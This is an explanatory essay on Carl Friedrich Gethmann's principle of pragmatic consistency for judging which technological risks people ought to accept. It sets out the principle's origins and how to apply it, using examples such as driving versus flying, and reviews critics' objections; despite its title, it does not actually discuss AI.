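# Gethmann's Principle of Pragmatic Consistency for Judging Technological and AI Risks

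## What the principle says and why Gethmann proposed it

The principle of pragmatic consistency is a rule for judging which risks a person ought to accept. The German philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann (born 1944) developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in his work on the ethics of technology. His standard example compares driving with flying. Nobody can prove to a stranger that she has to accept the risk of flying. But if she drives a car, and flying is less risky and serves her equally well, then she already takes a bigger risk than the one she turns down. By Gethmann's rule, she ought to be ready to fly.

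In *Rationale Risikobeurteilung* ("Rational Risk Assessment"), Gethmann writes, in translation, that "if you are willing to take on a risk or impose it on others", you must also be willing to take on a second risk that is no greater, provided that the benefit stays the same. A few lines later, Gethmann also allows the benefit to be greater. In symbols, someone who accepts an action with risk R₁ and benefit B₁ must be ready to accept another with risk R₂ and benefit B₂ whenever R₂ ≤ R₁ and B₂ ≥ B₁. The text began as a short talk to the members of a Berlin academy in December 2006 and appeared in the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften's *Risiko* (2007).

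The condition covers both taking a risk and imposing one, while the consequence covers only taking. A factory owner who exposes the neighbours to some risk must therefore be ready to bear one of that size himself, but on this wording his own conduct does not entitle him to expose them to a second. Gethmann's longest treatment of the subject, a 1993 essay, goes further. Wagner's dissertation, *Prolegomena zu einer Ethik des Risikos* (2003), quotes the essay at length and draws two conclusions from it. The first is that if a person has chosen actions with a certain degree of risk, others may impose that degree of risk on her in another case too (such a risk is *zumutbar*, reasonable to impose). A government that wants to build something dangerous will favour this permission. The second is that a person may expose others only to risks he would run himself, a limit that people living next to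 the site will prefer.

### Why technology raises the question

Gethmann argues that for most of history tools posed no special moral problem, since murder with a weapon is as wrong as murder with bare hands. Modern technology brings two complications, which *Ethical aspects of technical safety* (Gethmann 2003) puts at the root of the moral questions that technology now raises. The first is uncertainty. Many steps lie between switching on a complex installation and getting the intended result, so the operator may miss the goal or reach it along with effects that nobody wanted. The second is inequality, since those who bear the harm are often not those who benefit. Gethmann's stock example is the *Schlotbaron*, or chimney baron, whose works blow dirt into the air over the Ruhr while he enjoys the proceeds on the Riviera.

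In *Einführung in die Praktische Philosophie anhand von ausgewählten Problemfeldern*, a course text for the distance-learning university at Hagen, Gethmann, Pieper and colleagues (2010) give three reasons why the subject has become so central to ethics. People can do far more than they once could, they know far more, through science, about the consequences of their actions, and more people believe that everyone affected counts equally.

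In his chapter in that book, Gethmann also argues that acting under risk needs its own ethics only when the agent imposes the possible consequences on other people, because chance adds no new moral difficulty when they fall on the agent alone. The driving and flying example is a little misleading here, since the passenger mostly risks her own life. A power station is a better model of what worried him, because the people who make the decisions expose others living downwind to the risk.

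### Risk, acceptance and acceptability

People need a shared concept of risk before they can compare driving with flying. Gethmann starts from the adjective "risky", which describes actions. People act to reach a goal, and luck can interfere. They can resign themselves to that or try to guard against it. Insurance and calculated betting, which gave rise to probability theory, are attempts to do the second. Gethmann draws on these practices for the classical definition of risk. It defines the degree of a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, both expressed in numbers. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 euros and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 100,000 euros therefore count as equal risks, because both come to ten euros.

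Gethmann distinguishes danger, which threatens a particular person in a particular situation, from risk, which belongs to a type of situation and its typical participant. An insurer, for example, sets one premium for a whole class of customers, even though each customer's danger of falling ill changes all the time. A sensible driver wants both a seat belt, which protects against danger, and accident insurance, which provides against risk. Fear is not part of the risk calculation, since a nervous passenger is no more likely to crash than a calm one.

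Some psychologists and sociologists would add fear or aversion as a third factor. Gethmann replies that fear is very hard to express in a form that holds for everyone, and by "rational" he means holding for everyone. In 1993 he called his definition the only conceivable instrument for coping rationally with the luck involved in our actions, but he and his colleagues grant in their course text that other rational concepts of risk may exist. It is safer to rely on the more modest claim that this definition suits comparing and distributing risks, and that someone with another purpose may want a different one.

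The argument also depends on the distinction between *acceptance* and *acceptability*. *Acceptance* is how people actually behave towards risky actions, which social scientists can measure. *Acceptability* is normative and concerns whether people ought to accept a risk by rational standards. Gethmann explains it as the behaviour of an ideal decider, who makes no mistakes in thinking or execution. A public may accept an unacceptable risk or refuse an acceptable one.

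### Why the norm is hypothetical

Gethmann starts from revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from what people do rather than what they say, though critics doubt that conduct reveals so much. But he denies that a risk is acceptable just because people accept it. For example, he rejects the inference that because millions of people accept the risk of driving, a risk of that size is acceptable. His first objection is that this derives an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy: that people tolerate a risk does not show that they should. His second objection is that many people misjudge risks dramatically and make choices that violate elementary standards such as transitivity, by which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. So even if an "ought" could be derived from an "is", people's conduct would not provide a single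 standard of acceptable risk.

Gethmann also rejects setting aside what people accept and asking only what an ideal decider would do. In a passage that Wagner reproduces, he points out that even perfectly rational people would not all choose alike, because they have different preferences and are willing to stake different amounts. A mountaineer and a neighbour who never leaves the valley may both be fully rational. So no categorical imperative, a command that binds everyone whatever they want, can fix the right amount of risk, and nobody can justify a demand such as "Everyone ought to accept the risk of flying."

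The consistency of one person's choices remains open to criticism. The norm therefore takes the form of a hypothetical imperative: if you accept this, then accept that. In one of Gethmann's examples, someone who accepts the risk of mountaineering should also be ready to accept the risk of a scheduled flight. Kant, who coined the term, used it for an imperative that prescribes the means to an end a person already has, whereas Gethmann's imperative depends on a choice the person has already made.

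This avoids the is–ought problem because the "ought" comes from a normative premise, that people should be consistent in the risks they accept, and not from the facts. The argument about the driver combines that premise with two factual ones, that she drives and that flying is no riskier for a comparable benefit. She can restore consistency either by boarding the plane or by selling the car, though Gethmann's "must" tends to obscure the second option and he does not dwell on it. He holds that members of modern societies who want to profit from the achievements of those societies have to show a matching and well-considered readiness for risk.

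Although the rule is conditional, Gethmann described it as potentially a very strong intervention in how people actually behave. In 1987 he had already used the toll of road traffic as a measure for other technologies. However, he considers the principle plausible only for people who are prepared to sort risks into classes and compare them within a class.

### A rule that everyone could follow

A driver who refuses to fly may not care if she is accused of inconsistency. Gethmann's answer to her comes from his general view of ethics as the art of settling conflicts by argument. A conflict arises when people pursue goals that cannot all be achieved. They can settle it by force, by persuasion, or by giving reasons. If only members of one tribe, class or religious denomination may take part in the reasoning, the resulting rules can work well within the group but fail in conflicts with outsiders.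 Gethmann therefore includes everyone who can make a demand, and he looks for rules that everyone could follow.

That is a Kantian programme. Kant tests a maxim, a person's own rule of action, by asking whether it could hold as a rule for all. Gethmann thinks this test takes consequences into account, contrary to the usual reading of Kant. To see what is wrong with "I will break my promises when it benefits me", one has to imagine a society in which everyone acts that way and notice that the institution of promising would no longer exist there. People therefore consider consequences when looking for a rule, but the rule binds them once they have found it. Without this reading, Kant's ethics would be an odd basis for an ethics of risk, which deals with consequences throughout.

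A universal rule cannot require everyone to accept the same amount of risk, but it can require each person to apply her own standard consistently. Gethmann calls this a demand for reliability. If someone's way of life shows how much risk she tolerates, others should be able to rely on her to keep to that standard.

The principle seems closest to Kant's ethics when people impose risks on others. A factory owner who exposes others to dangers he would never accept himself could hardly want everyone to act on his maxim. He also violates the Golden Rule, which Gethmann cites as a familiar ethical principle. A lone driver who is afraid of flying is a harder case. She is inconsistent, but her inconsistency may wrong nobody, and it is a fault only because of the further demand for reliability. Gethmann also concedes that nobody can argue people into wanting to settle their conflicts by argument,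 so the principle cannot be used to persuade someone who prefers force.

### Where the idea came from

Gethmann claims no great originality for this framework. He considers *Risk* (1983), by the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, the standard work. It represents what he calls the ruling doctrine in the philosophy of risk, and he thinks Rescher answered many of the questions satisfactorily. He credits Rescher, for instance, with warning against the opposite mistakes of treating risk as a thing in the world and treating it as a construct that people may make up as they please. Gethmann links the second mistake to the sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose book on the "risk society" came out in 1986.

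Gethmann developed the principle before he became director of the Europäische Akademie at Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. He used the argument in 1987. A footnote in his Hagen chapter dates the principle's first formulation to a 1991 essay, and he worked it out in a long 1993 essay in a volume on acting under risk in the "environmental state". According to his curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf* (Gethmann, 2025), he had taught at Essen since the 1970s and qualified as a professor in 1978 with a thesis on the rules of argument. That work may explain his interest in consistency. He sat on a working group on environmental standards at the West Berlin academy of sciences from 1987 to 1991, and on one about the environmental state from 1988 to 1993. He directed the Europäische Akademie from 1 April 1996 until the end of February 2012 and served on the German Ethics Council from 2013 to 2021.

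The academy carried out technology assessment, the study of what new technologies may bring about, to guide politicians and the public. Its working groups produced book-length studies. *Veröffentlichungen* (Gethmann 2024) lists volumes on robotics, nanotechnology, radioactive waste disposal and xenotransplantation, the transfer of animal organs or tissue into people. In the late 1990s the academy developed an approach called "rational technology assessment". *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (Grunwald and Frigo 2026), an interview with Gethmann's former deputy Armin Grunwald, traces this approach to a heated debate between social scientists and philosophers. Supporters of the approach held that facts about a technology are necessary for good advice but never sufficient. They also held that people can settle disputes about acceptability with reasons rather than leave them to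 bargaining. The principle of pragmatic consistency depends on this second conviction.

The academy also followed Rescher in distinguishing the rationality of assertions, means and ends, so an assessment had to examine a technology's purposes as well as its effects. Grunwald now stresses that such reasoning always starts from some prior agreement among the participants, and he places it "far away from any universalism". This is hard to reconcile with Gethmann's search for rules that hold for everyone, although the two may be addressing different questions, namely what an argument has to start from and who may take part in it. Grunwald stopped using the "rational" label more than ten years ago because it suggested technocracy to many people and made other approaches sound irrational.

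## How to apply the principle step by step

Applying the principle requires answering five questions in order: which risks count, which accepted risk serves as the yardstick, how large the two risks are, whether their benefits match, and what conclusion follows from the comparison. Gethmann offers some guidance on each question, but it is spread across several texts and leaves some of the choices to the user.

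### Which risks count

In his 1993 essay, as Wagner summarises it, Gethmann draws several distinctions to keep paradoxes out of risk comparisons. One is between *chosen* risks, which a person takes by acting, and *given* risks, which she merely lives under. Only chosen risks may enter a comparison, presumably because only they show how much risk a person is willing to accept. Buying a motorcycle, for example, shows something about a woman's tolerance for danger, while growing up below a dam does not. The same chemical works is a chosen risk for the firm that builds it and a given one for the child next door, so nobody may cite the child's exposure to it as proof that she would also accept a waste incinerator.

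Gethmann also separates *direct* from *inverted* risks. A risk is direct if people could fairly expect the harm not to happen. In his lottery example, he assumes, generously, that someone who buys a ticket may fairly expect to win, so losing counts as a harm. Someone who finds a valid ticket in the street is not entitled to expect this, so if it loses he has only missed a windfall. By this distinction, an accident at a nuclear plant is a direct risk, while the consequences of cheaper electricity are risks of nuclear power only in the inverted sense. Gethmann says the harm must be directly connected with the intentions behind the action. This requirement stops people from padding the list of risks, but it is vague, and it is not obvious whether the theft of reactor fuel for a bomb would meet it.

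In a *standard* risk, we can identify both the person who acts and the person affected, as when a factory discharges waste upstream of a fishing village. If the agent or victim is described as "nature", "circumstances" or "society", the risk is non-standard, and Gethmann excludes it from rational assessment. He also warns that an unnoticed risk may still exist, although people can't assess it until they notice it.

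### Finding the reference risk

The reference risk is the accepted risk against which the new one is measured. The user has to find it in someone's conduct, and which of Wagner's two readings of the principle the user applies determines whose conduct to examine.

The permissive reading says that others may ask people to bear a degree of risk they already choose, so the user looks at the people who would bear the new risk. The fairness reading says that people may impose only risks they would take themselves, so the user looks at the people who would impose it. The results can differ. Suppose a company wants to build an incinerator in a valley full of keen skiers, and its directors live far away and avoid every danger they can. The skiers' conduct may support the plan under the permissive reading, while the directors' conduct rules it out under the fairness reading. A careful user should check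 both, because the permissive reading alone would let very cautious people impose risks on bold ones.

A single daring act is weak evidence of how much risk a person accepts. In their course text, Gethmann and colleagues tie the accepted degree of risk to the choice of a *Lebensform*, a way of life, and someone who makes one parachute jump for charity has hardly chosen a parachutist's life. They also let the demand for consistency apply to groups, which makes it usable in politics but requires the user to show that the group's members share the relevant habit.

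The way of life must also be freely chosen. Gethmann concedes that the inference fails where psychological or social pressure has decided how someone lives, or where tradition has shaped it. A nurse who works nights in a village without buses has to drive, so we can infer little from her driving about the risks she is willing to accept.

Gethmann extends the argument because people also consent through delegates and representatives, and others sometimes have to anticipate their consent. When no real discussion with the affected people is conceivable, he proposes a *fictive discourse*, in which the decision-makers imagine a particular affected person as an opponent and work out the arguments they would have to put to her. The usual rules of argument apply, and the principle of pragmatic consistency is the decisive test of rationality.

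If a patient is in a coma, the participants can ask how she used to live. A person born a century from now has no past conduct, so the permissive reading cannot be applied. The decision-makers can still ask whether they would take the risk themselves, so the fairness reading is more useful for distant generations.

### Measuring and comparing

In the simplest case, the user multiplies probability by harm for each risk and compares the products. For road travel, she can take the probability from recorded frequencies. A new type of reactor has no such record, so someone has to estimate the probability. Gethmann allows personal estimates without requiring them to match observed frequencies. But where good records exist, it is better to use them, because otherwise a nervous passenger could avoid the argument's conclusion by overestimating the chance of a crash.

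The two harms may be of different kinds. Gethmann recommends forming *risk classes*, groups of risks similar enough to compare. Close options, such as travelling by car and by plane, are easier to compare, he says, but he does not restrict the method to them, and he discusses skiing alongside living next to a nuclear power station. In his view, people can compare unlike things by projecting both onto a third scale. Courts do this when they award money for pain, and Gethmann points out that anyone who thinks pain and money are utterly incomparable would have to abolish such awards. He admits that the willingness to compare has limits, but he does not say where they lie.

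Wagner prefers to keep comparisons as close as possible and complains that Gethmann never works through one in monetary terms. Keeping them close seems like good practical advice. A user does best to start with risks that involve the same type of harm and the same type of victim, and to justify every departure from that.

Where several kinds of harm are in play, Gethmann turns to multi-attribute utility theory, a method for scoring options on several goals at once. The parties first combine their goals into one list and give each goal a scale. They check that no relevant option is missing. Experts then forecast how far each option would serve each goal, and where no objective measure exists the parties settle the scores among themselves. A decision tree shows where someone chooses and where chance takes over. The parties also give each goal a weight. In standard notation, the utility of an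 outcome c is

U(c) = w₁u₁(c) + w₂u₂(c) + … + wₙuₙ(c)

where uᵢ is the score on goal i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, each counted according to its probability:

E = p₁U(c₁) + p₂U(c₂) + … + pₘU(cₘ)

Suppose a town chose a landfill years ago and is now considering replacing it with an incinerator that would handle the same amount of waste. The townspeople give health a weight of 0.5, property 0.3 and landscape 0.2. They score each outcome from 0 (the worst damage) to 1 (no damage).

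| Option and outcome | Probability | Health | Property | Landscape | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landfill, ordinary year | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Landfill, leak | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Incinerator, ordinary year | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| Incinerator, fire | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The landfill scores 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.29, or about 0.76, and the incinerator about 0.80. Since the scores measure freedom from damage, the incinerator is the smaller risk, and people who chose the landfill should be ready to accept the incinerator. But if health gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two goals 0.1 each, the landfill scores 0.81 and the incinerator 0.79, so the argument no longer holds. Gethmann acknowledges that the verdict depends on the decision-makers' estimates and preferences as well as the method. He values the method because it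 makes a complicated problem easier to grasp as a whole, and he expects people to accept a transparent decision more readily.

The scores in this example cover only harm. If the townspeople had added cheap heating as a fourth goal, they would have counted that benefit twice, once in the measure of risk and again at the next step.

### Checking the benefit

The new option must bring at least as much benefit as the old one. Gethmann does not specify who has to receive it, but the natural test is the benefit to the person who bears the risk, because a factory owner's profits do not benefit the people who breathe the factory's pollution.

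This condition leaves many cases undecided. The principle cannot settle whether to accept a new option that is safer but less useful, or one that is slightly riskier but vastly more useful, because it provides no way to weigh safety against usefulness. Cost–benefit analysis would produce a verdict in both cases. The principle covers only options that are at least as good on both counts, which makes it narrower but easier to defend.

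### Drawing the conclusion and sharing the burden

The conclusion has to be conditional, as in "If these people go on living as they do, they should be ready to take this risk too."

Being ready to take a risk does not settle who should carry how much of it. Gethmann treats that as a question of distributive justice. He does not begin from equal shares, since people differ in their needs and aims. What he wants to be equal is the right to take part in the argument about distribution and the duty to abide by the result. For risks and benefits in particular, he gives four rules:

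- *Readiness to take risks:* be prepared to take on risks similar to those you have already accepted or imposed on others.
- *Sharing of benefits:* let the people who bear the risks share in the benefits as far as possible.
- *Imposing risks:* choose among risky options so that those who have benefited least so far gain the greatest relative advantage.
- *Provision:* act so that you can compensate the risk-bearers as far as possible if harm occurs.

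Gethmann derives only the readiness rule directly from the principle, so a developer could accept the principle and dispute the other rules without contradicting himself. Gethmann considers those rules easy to justify within his general framework, and they still matter a great deal in practice. In the incinerator case, they would support cheap heat for the nearest streets, a site and design that favour the district that has gained least from the town's past projects, and a fund or insurance policy set up before the first fire. Money cannot compensate people who die, which is presumably one reason for the words "as far as possible".

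Gethmann concedes that these rules run into serious difficulty when the actions of a whole society interlock. To sketch a way forward, he and his colleagues describe a model from *An Anatomy of Values* (1971) by the American legal scholar Charles Fried. Each person has a life plan, which includes a *risk budget* that matches her goals to the risks she will take for them. Risky actions reduce the budget, opportunities increase it, and she takes no more risks once it is used up.

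For risks between people, Fried replaces the personal budget with a *risk pool*. Someone who imposes a risk on another person adds that amount of risk to the pool, and the person exposed to it withdraws the same amount. For opportunities, the entries are reversed. The distribution is just when the accounts balance between each pair of people. If a motorist and a farmer endanger each other equally, she by driving past his house and he by spraying near hers, their accounts balance, even if the risk takes a larger share of the farmer's personal budget. Fried allows one person to impose a risk on another only if everybody would accept it, including the person who imposes it. This condition is close to the fairness reading of Gethmann's principle.

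The budget adds a running total to the bare principle. Comparing two options shows only that the second is no worse than the first, while the budget also counts the risks a person has already taken. Gethmann and his colleagues call such models idealisations and do not know what common unit to use for measuring risk, how to treat foolhardy or cowardly people, or what to do when attitudes change.

### Driving against flying

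Driving and flying suit the method well. Most people who drive or fly choose to, the harm is the same, and both can get a traveller from Hamburg to Munich. Choosing the unit of comparison is harder. The German science programme Quarks reports that the Federal Statistical Office considers the passenger-kilometre (one person travelling one kilometre) the best basis for comparing means of transport.

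Allianz pro Schiene's *Bahn, Bus und Auto im Verkehrssicherheitsvergleich* (2017) shows how such a rate is calculated. Between 2007 and 2016, an average of 1,903 car occupants died on German roads each year, while people travelled an average of 899 billion passenger-kilometres by car. That is 2.12 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. The organisation lobbies for railways, but it uses official data. For 2011 to 2020, Allianz pro Schiene (2021) gives a rate of 1.72 for cars and 0.03 for trains. At the car rate, the risk of dying on the roughly 800-kilometre drive from Hamburg to Munich is about 1.4 in a million.

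These comparisons have no matching German figure for planes. Allianz pro Schiene's *Mit Sicherheit Bahn* (2015) leaves out air travel because so much of it crosses borders. American data allow a rough estimate. *The safest transport modes ranked by statistics from 10 years of data*, from the aviation website turbli, uses US Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures and finds commercial flying about 130 times safer than driving per hour. If a plane travels ten times as fast as a car, flying is about 1,300 times safer per kilometre. American roads are deadlier than German ones, so the difference should be smaller for a German driver, but flying would still be much safer.

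By the hourly ratio, a 75-minute flight to Munich is about as dangerous as 35 seconds in a car, and the drive there takes around eight hours. Most of the risk of flying probably comes from the drive to the airport.

But the unit can change the answer if the trips are not alike. According to Statistisches Bundesamt's *Verkehr auf einen Blick* (2013), the average journey in Germany in 2010, by all means of transport, was 11.7 kilometres. A car journey of that length carries a risk of about one in 50 million at the 1.72 rate, or one in 40 million at the older rate of 2.12. Allianz pro Schiene reports that 161 air passengers died in the European Union in 2008. For a flight that year to have been as safe as an 11.7-kilometre drive, about 6.5 billion passengers would have had to fly, and far fewer did. To match the car's safety per kilometre, passengers would have had to fly only about 76 billion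 kilometres in total (76 million people flying 1,000 kilometres each), and European air traffic was much larger than that. So in a bad year, flying was safer than driving per kilometre but more dangerous per trip.

According to Allianz pro Schiene, part of the explanation is that a crash is more likely during take-off and landing, so measuring risk per kilometre makes long flights look safer than short ones.

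Under the benefit condition, the principle applies only where the benefits match, so the right comparison for a flight to Munich is a drive to Munich, not a drive to the supermarket. For the same journey, flying is safer by either unit. It is also safer when compared with the risk in the driver's way of life, since someone who drives 10,000 kilometres a year accepts a yearly risk of about one in 58,000. Gethmann's conclusion therefore holds for a driver who can freely choose between the two. It does not oblige her to prefer the plane to the train, which is also safer than the car, because the principle limits what she may consistently refuse but does not rank the remaining options.

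### The 9,000 road deaths

In 1987 Gethmann used the same reasoning on a much larger scale. West Germany accepted road traffic even though it killed about 9,000 people a year. He argued that anyone who accepts this must also accept the same risk from other technical installations. Critics reject the inference, but working through it shows how heavily the result depends on choices that his sentence leaves open.

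Road traffic is a chosen risk for most motorists but a given one for a child on the pavement, and the 9,000 include pedestrians. The claim therefore applies only to people who drive by choice, or who support road traffic knowing that it kills others, and not to everyone who lives near a road.

The size of the risk can mean the total for the country or the risk to each person. Measured as a total, it would permit another technology to kill 9,000 people a year on average. Because the formula multiplies probability by harm, an installation that killed nobody for 99 years and 900,000 people in the hundredth would count as an equal risk. The risk to each person is about one in 6,800 a year, since West Germany had about 61 million inhabitants. If 50,000 people lived near a plant and each bore that risk, about seven of them would die in an average year.

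Seven and 9,000 come from the same statistic, but using one or the other as the limit would permit very different levels of risk. The individual figure, seven, fits the principle better because Gethmann bases the principle on the degree of risk that a person accepts through her way of life, and someone who drives to work accepts only the risk to herself, not the total of 9,000 deaths.

The 1987 sentence also lacks the benefit condition that Gethmann later included. With that condition added, the claim is that a person who drives by choice should be ready to bear a yearly risk of death of up to one in 6,800 from another installation, provided that it benefits her at least as much as the roads do. Few single power stations could justify the full level of risk, because road traffic serves an entire country and few stations would benefit their neighbours as much. Even if an installation met this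 condition, the rules on distribution would still require the operator to share the gains and provide for compensation.

The allowance also shrinks as roads become safer. The figure of 1,903 deaths a year between 2007 and 2016 covers only car occupants, so it is not directly comparable with the 9,000, but it comes from a larger, reunited country. An operator who relied on the 1987 figure today would be appealing to a risk that German drivers no longer take.

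## Where the principle goes wrong and what can be said in reply

Objections to the principle matter little for a traveller choosing between car and plane, but they do matter when a firm or a government cites people's habits to justify exposing them to something new. Gethmann answered several of these objections in his 1993 essay. Ten years later, Wagner examined his answers and found most of them inadequate.

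### Can accepting one risk justify another?

Critics often say that skiing and living next to a nuclear power station are incomparable. Wagner points out that they may mean that no common scale exists for the two risks, or that a common scale would not help, because a woman's readiness to ski gives nobody a reason to expose her to the risk of a reactor. A critic can make the second objection even while accepting that a common scale exists.

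Gethmann's reply is about scales. He argues that courts put a price on pain when they award compensation, and that people choose a scale by convention, to suit their purpose. The reply succeeds as far as it goes, since a skiing accident and a reactor accident can both kill, and we can compare the chances. Wagner grants this but sees a practical obstacle to using money as the scale. Societies spend very different sums on saving a life in different fields, so it is unclear which price to use.

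The claim about justification still holds. A court that awards 5,000 euros for a broken leg has put a price on the injury, but it has not given anyone permission to break a leg for that sum. To get from comparing risks to permitting them, Gethmann needs the further premise that a person's readiness to bear a risk in one setting carries over to another, which the critic denies.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a reason to side with the critic in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000). He rejects the idea that every sector of society should follow the same safety standard, because decisions about risk are always part of larger decisions. Road safety depends on how people plan their towns, and breast cancer screening on how they organise preventive medicine. Villagers who put up with a dangerous road because they need a link to the next town have made a decision about their village, without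 approving a level of risk that a chemical company can apply elsewhere.

Gethmann can reply by grouping risks into classes, so that a person's readiness to take one risk carries over only to similar risks. This works for comparing car and plane travel, where the traveller faces much the same decision each time, but it works badly for comparing the risks of skiing with those of a nuclear reactor, which he wanted to allow.

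### Risks that add up

Wagner imagines people who live near a chemical works with a risk of 5 on a scale of 10. Someone proposes an incinerator with a risk of 4. The incinerator passes the test because 4 is less than 5, but it would raise the residents' total risk to 9.

Probabilities make the problem clearer. Suppose a woman drives to work and thereby accepts a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Ten firms then propose ten installations, one after another, each of which would expose her to another 1 in 10,000. None of these risks is greater than the one she already takes, so each installation passes. If the risks are independent, her yearly risk is now

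1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹¹ ≈ 11/10,000

Over forty years, her chance of dying from one of these causes rises from about 0.4 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. Nothing in her conduct shows that she would accept that increase.

Gethmann replied that a risk comparison concerns single options, not totals. It assumes that a person chooses one of several options. If she flies to Munich instead of driving, she takes only the risk of flying, so there is nothing to add up.

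Wagner accepts this as an account of how to compare risks but not as a defence of the principle, because Gethmann used the principle differently in 1987. Gethmann argued then from road deaths to other technical installations, although nobody was proposing to replace roads with power stations. He also never reworded the principle to restrict it to replacements, and Wagner suspects an evasive manoeuvre. Wagner says the reply works only where a safer new plant replaces a more dangerous old one.

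Wagner seems right about this. If the principle covers only replacements, the objection no longer applies, but the principle loses most of its use for new technologies, which are usually used alongside the old ones.

The benefit condition provides a better reply than Gethmann's. If each of the ten installations benefits the woman as much as her car does, she gets eleven benefits for eleven risks. If the first risk was worth taking for its benefit, it is not obvious why the eleventh would not be. But this holds only if we measure each benefit by what it adds to the life she already has, and a tenth power station adds very little to a house that already has electricity. She may also have a limit on the total risk she will accept, as in Fried's model of the risk budget, and the bare principle contains no such limit.

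### The smoker and the loosened safety rules

Barbara Skorupinski and Konrad Ott raised a related objection in 2000, which Wagner quotes. They argue that by Gethmann's criterion, someone who takes only one or two risks in her life must accept many more. A smoker must accept carcinogens in her surroundings, within legal limits. Having accepted those, she must accept car traffic, then large industrial plants, and so on without end.

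If only the size of a risk counts, the smoker would have to accept nearly every industrial installation without the intermediate steps. Hansson puts the chance that smoking shortens a smoker's life at about 50 per cent, and hardly any installation poses a risk close to that. A company could then justify a dangerous plant more easily in a town with many smokers.

Wagner doubts that any argument from revealed preferences can escape this. But Gethmann's own restrictions break the chain if the user takes them seriously. Polluted air doesn't give the smoker the pleasure of a cigarette, so the argument fails at the first step unless the pollution comes with another benefit she values as much. And if she breathes the pollution only because a factory has opened nearby, it is a given risk and cannot serve as the reference risk for the next step. Her addiction also casts doubt on whether she chose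 freely to smoke.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow found a paradox in the argument that new risks may be as high as the risks people have "already accepted". If other industries became more dangerous, the authorities could relax the safety rules for nuclear power stations and large chemical plants.

Counting only chosen risks helps here too, because a danger that people merely suffer does not raise the reference risk. But if people choose more danger, say because motorcycling becomes fashionable, it would be strange if a reactor's operator could then spend less on its cooling system. The motorcyclists might still find that the reactor as a whole brings them enough benefit for its risk, but the weaker cooling system gives them only slightly cheaper electricity.

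The way to avoid Perrow's result is to apply the benefit condition to each avoidable part of a risk, by asking what people would lose if the operator removed that part. Gethmann does not say this. Without this step, a useful installation can pass the test even if it has dangers that its operator could remove for very little money.

### Choice and benefit

Wagner closes by objecting that the principle takes no account of benefit and does not distinguish voluntary from involuntary risks. Both objections are fair against the 1987 argument about road deaths. In 2006, three years after Wagner's dissertation, Gethmann presented a version that holds the benefit equal, so the objection about benefit does not apply to it.

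The objection about voluntariness is harder to dismiss. Gethmann restricts the principle to freely chosen risks, as Wagner himself reports, but this restriction applies only to the risk a person already takes. The principle does not require that she be free to refuse the new one. Rath (2008), in *Ethik des Risikos*, distinguishes individual risks, which people run themselves, from transferred risks, which fall on people who did not create them. An argument that a skier should accept an incinerator moves from an individual risk to a transferred one.

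Most people care about this difference. In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff (1994) draws on surveys in which laypeople wanted more safety from some technologies than from others. They would expect greater benefits from a technology that imposes its risks on them than from an equally risky one they can choose to avoid. Fischhoff leaves open whether regulators should follow the public in this.

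A defender of the principle could count the freedom to stop as part of the benefit. A skier can stop skiing when the weather turns bad, but someone living near an incinerator can't stop being exposed to its risks as easily, so their benefits are not equal. This would repair the principle, but imposed risks would then seldom pass its test.

### The sheer size fallacy

Hansson's *Fallacies of Risk* lists ten errors common in public debates about risk, beginning with the "sheer size fallacy". This is the argument that because people accept risk X, and risk Y is smaller than X, they should accept Y. It wrongly treats size as the only thing that matters. As Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, it also matters whether a man who hopes to earn a fortune endangers himself or somebody else. Two equally large risks may therefore not be equally acceptable.

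Gethmann's 1987 argument is clearly an example of the fallacy, since his only reason for accepting other installations is that they would kill no more people than road traffic does. The later principle, with its benefit condition, risk classes and explicit norm of consistency, is more careful, and its conclusion follows from its premises. To show that it is still flawed, a critic needs a case in which Y is no riskier than X, just as useful and of the same kind, but a person may reasonably object to Y.

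Suppose a farmer sprays his own field and breathes in some of the spray. His neighbour wants to spray the same product on a field of the same size on the other side of his house, and she will pay him as much as he earns by spraying his own. The possible harm to him and the benefit he receives are the same in both cases. If she asks him first, he can hardly refuse on grounds of danger, but if she starts spraying without asking, he has a complaint that his own spraying does not invalidate.

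So the principle holds up well as advice to the person who would bear the risk, but anyone else who uses it to justify imposing that risk commits the sheer size fallacy. Gethmann could avoid this by treating imposed risks as a separate class. Nobody could then use the principle to argue from a chosen risk to an imposed one, as a government planning a power station would want to do.

### What conduct reveals

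The objections so far mostly grant that a person's conduct shows how much risk she accepts, but Fischhoff doubts this. In his view, people choose courses of action, and the risks come with them. The same driver may take a greater risk to overtake a slow car and a smaller one by waiting to drive home until well after the bars have closed. She has no fixed level of acceptable risk, because the risk she accepts depends on what she gains by it. Gethmann's benefit condition partly answers this objection, because it compares risks together with their benefits.

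Fischhoff also argues that we can infer little about people's values from their behaviour unless we know what they believed and what constraints they were under. In *Rationale Risiko-Kriterien für Hochtechnologien?* (2006), the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin cites figures showing that American college students guessed on average that smoking killed 2,400 people a year in the United States, when the true figure was about 150,000. A student who takes up smoking in that belief has knowingly accepted only about one-sixtieth of the real risk, and it would be unfair to treat her as having accepted all of it.

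Using her own estimates throughout does not solve the problem either. The same students estimated 650 deaths a year on commercial flights, when the true figure was 130. Someone who overestimates the risk of flying by that much may refuse to fly without being inconsistent.

The natural remedy is to give people the correct figures and see what they do. Fischhoff would interview people about risks they seem to have ignored, asking whether they cared, had an accurate idea of the danger, would make the same decision again, and had thought about it at all. If a driver hears the figures and still chooses to drive, her conduct is much better evidence than a statistic about road use. Gethmann has little reason to resist this, since he wants people to settle conflicts by argument.

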